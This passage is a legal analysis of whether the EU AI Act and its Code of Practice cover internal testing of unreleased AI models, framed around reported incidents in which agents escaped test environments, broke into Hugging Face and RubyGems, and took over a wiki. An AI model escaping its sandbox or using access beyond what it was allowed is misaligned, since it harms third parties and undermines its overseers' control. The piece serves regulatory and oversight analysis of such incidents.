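On the third premise, Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", focused on when a product reaches the market. Gori also pointed to EU product liability law, which lets manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that they lost control of a product unintentionally. He asked whether such a defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the escape.

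The companies' case depends most on the fourth premise, which is partly a matter of fact. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). This wording suggests that other models were involved. If OpenAI had already released one of them, the exemption would not cover that model.

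### The argument that the Act does apply

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its placing on the market or use. The word "development" would add little if no duties applied before release. The duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission can also arise before training ends. Under Recital 114, providers should take measures throughout a model's life cycle.

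A company could reply that an assessment made at release can still look back at development. For example, before selling the model, the provider would have to check whether someone had planted a hidden weakness in the training data. A duty to notify the Commission early also does not prove that every other duty starts early. The wording of Articles 52 and 55 therefore supports the Commission's position but does not settle the matter.

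The scope guidelines and the Code both cover the model's whole life cycle. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's "retirement". But the guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary, so neither can narrow an exemption in the Act.

The Commission has a better argument if a company has related models on the market. Under the guidelines, all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run are the same model. If OpenAI tested a new version of a model it already sold, that model had already been placed on the market, and the exemption for testing before that point no longer applied. The Commission most needs this link between the tested version and a released one, because otherwise it would have to persuade a court that the duties can apply to a model nobody has released.

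An unnamed Commission official made a narrower argument, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

This position leaves ordinary research alone, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market, but Article 55 applies only if there is a GPAI model and a provider. The position could also treat two developers differently when they had managed risk equally badly. If both used equally weak test environments and only one developer's model escaped, only that developer would face enforcement. The broader life-cycle argument avoids this problem because the duty to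 assess risks would apply to both from the start.

### Three kinds of model

The answer depends heavily on which model a company was testing:

| Model | If duties begin at release | If duties follow the whole life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Never released | No duties, unless the internal use itself counts as placing on the market | Duties from the start of the large pre-training run |
| Unreleased successor from the same pre-training run as a released model | Duties apply if both versions are one model, as the guidelines say | Duties apply |
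| Unreleased successor from a new run | No duties until release | Duties from the start of the new run |
| Released model used internally | Duties apply | Duties apply |

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model trains a larger one that only its own researchers will use. The life-cycle argument is weakest here, because the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. If the developer never does so, it is unclear who would owe the duties.

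Andrš argues that companies still cannot assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. Recital 97 partly supports this. Under the recital, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the developer used the larger model to filter dangerous requests from its chatbot's customers, that use could be essential to the service, in which case the guidelines would treat the model as placed on the market.

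Research is a harder case. Andrš notes that AI companies say their systems are heavily involved in developing new ones. A company could probably serve its customers without a model that helps its engineers write code. The claim that the model was not essential would be less convincing if the company came to rely on it to produce each commercial update.

The condition about people's rights is also uncertain. A break-in can expose personal data, so the Commission could argue that the use was no longer purely internal. However, the recital seems to cover how a company chooses to use its model, for example to assess employees, rather than accidents. Recitals also only help interpret the articles, so they cannot create a duty on their own.

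Suppose the developer releases the 400-billion-parameter model in September 2027, trains it further and tests the new, unreleased version in January 2028. Under the guidelines, both versions count as one model, so the exemption no longer applies. The developer could ask a court to reject that interpretation, but this would be awkward if it had relied on the same interpretation to use one set of documentation for every update.

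If the successor comes from a new pre-training run, Scannell thinks the developer has no duties for it until release, although its tests and documents must be ready by then. The Commission thinks the developer must already assess and limit the risks while training the model. Article 52 gives the Commission's view some support, because it requires the developer to notify the Commission of the new model during this period. But outsiders rarely know which run a version comes from, so the AI Office may have to ask the companies before it can tell which rule applies.

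The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it does not cover internal tests of a model already on sale. A company could argue that it was testing an agent, which counts as a separate AI system. That system might be exempt, but Article 55 applies to the underlying model and covers risks from its use. If Anthropic's agents ran on a version of Claude that customers could already buy, the Commission would have a much easier case against Anthropic than it has against OpenAI over its internal-only model.

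### What the Commission could pursue

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would be true only if the Act covers internal research. The Commission could avoid that question by looking at released models instead. If tests showed that one version tended to leave its environment, the developer would have good reason to check whether its released versions did too. A risk assessment of those released versions that ignored the incident could be inadequate even if the tested version was exempt.

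The timing may also make it harder to fine OpenAI. The company disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so OpenAI could challenge a fine for conduct that ended before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failing that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

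Even if the duties were found to cover internal models, the practical effect might be limited. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this has no effect on a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company fixes the problem. These limits would also work on an unreleased model.

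One objection to enforcement is that it could discourage companies from running difficult tests. The Code requires tests of dangerous cyber abilities, and a developer that fears a fine for every accident may choose easier ones. This is a good reason to judge a company by its precautions rather than by the accident alone, but a weaker reason to exempt the tests entirely, because a company that runs dangerous tests should also contain them properly.

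### What each reading means for incident reporting

If the duties begin at release, Article 55 does not require a company to report a breakout by an unreleased model. If they cover the model's whole life cycle, the company must report the breakout, provided it counts as a serious incident. Whether the Act covers an incident and whether the incident is serious enough to report are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

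OpenAI handled three incidents differently:

| Incident | What happened | What OpenAI told the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a site for sharing software | OpenAI's AI systems infiltrated the site in May | No formal report by September, though the Office was in contact with the company |
| A German wiki | Agents took over a dormant wiki in the spring | A serious incident report, date not public |
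| Hugging Face | Agents broke into the platform in July | It disclosed the breach to the Office and to the public |

RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Soares says a report on the incident was required, but Euractiv is more cautious about whether the duty applied. The four-day suspension was disruptive but not obviously "serious harm to property".

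The wiki is an even less obvious case. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that nobody died and that critical infrastructure kept running. The Commission confirmed the report in September but did not say which article OpenAI had filed it under. Since a report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, OpenAI can send one and still argue that the Act does not cover testing.

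*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty matters most when a breakout happens long before release. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model had broken into another company on 1 June 2027, three months before its release, and the developer had noticed at once. If the duties already applied and this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have to report it by 6 June under the Code's five-day deadline. If the duties began only at release, the AI Office might first learn of the breach from the Model Report in September.

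By then the Office would have lost three months in which to ask about the developer's security or warn other companies. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide what, when and how to report after such breakouts, and that governments are demanding change.

### Whether signing the Code commits a company to more

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code's safety chapter, which commits them to work before release, including preparing a Framework and running tests during training. If a court decided that the Act's duties begin only at release, some of these commitments would go beyond what the Act requires.

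Hennis points out that the Code also covers near-misses, which the Act does not mention. A signatory whose agent almost escaped may therefore have to reconsider its safeguards even if it has no incident to report.

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking a commitment in the Code, because Article 101 concerns breaches of the Act. But a signatory that ignored its commitments during testing could no longer cite them in its defence, and if the Commission found a breach of the Act after release, it could treat the broken commitments as evidence of negligence.

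Signing the Code probably adds little for a model that never reaches the market. The safety chapter covers GPAI models with systemic risk and relies on the Act's definitions, so a model outside those definitions is arguably outside the Code as well. Signing matters most for a successor that the company plans to release. OpenAI, a signatory, has promised to manage the risks of such a model while training it. Meta has made no such promise under the Code, so the Commission would have to show that the Act itself requires this work before release.
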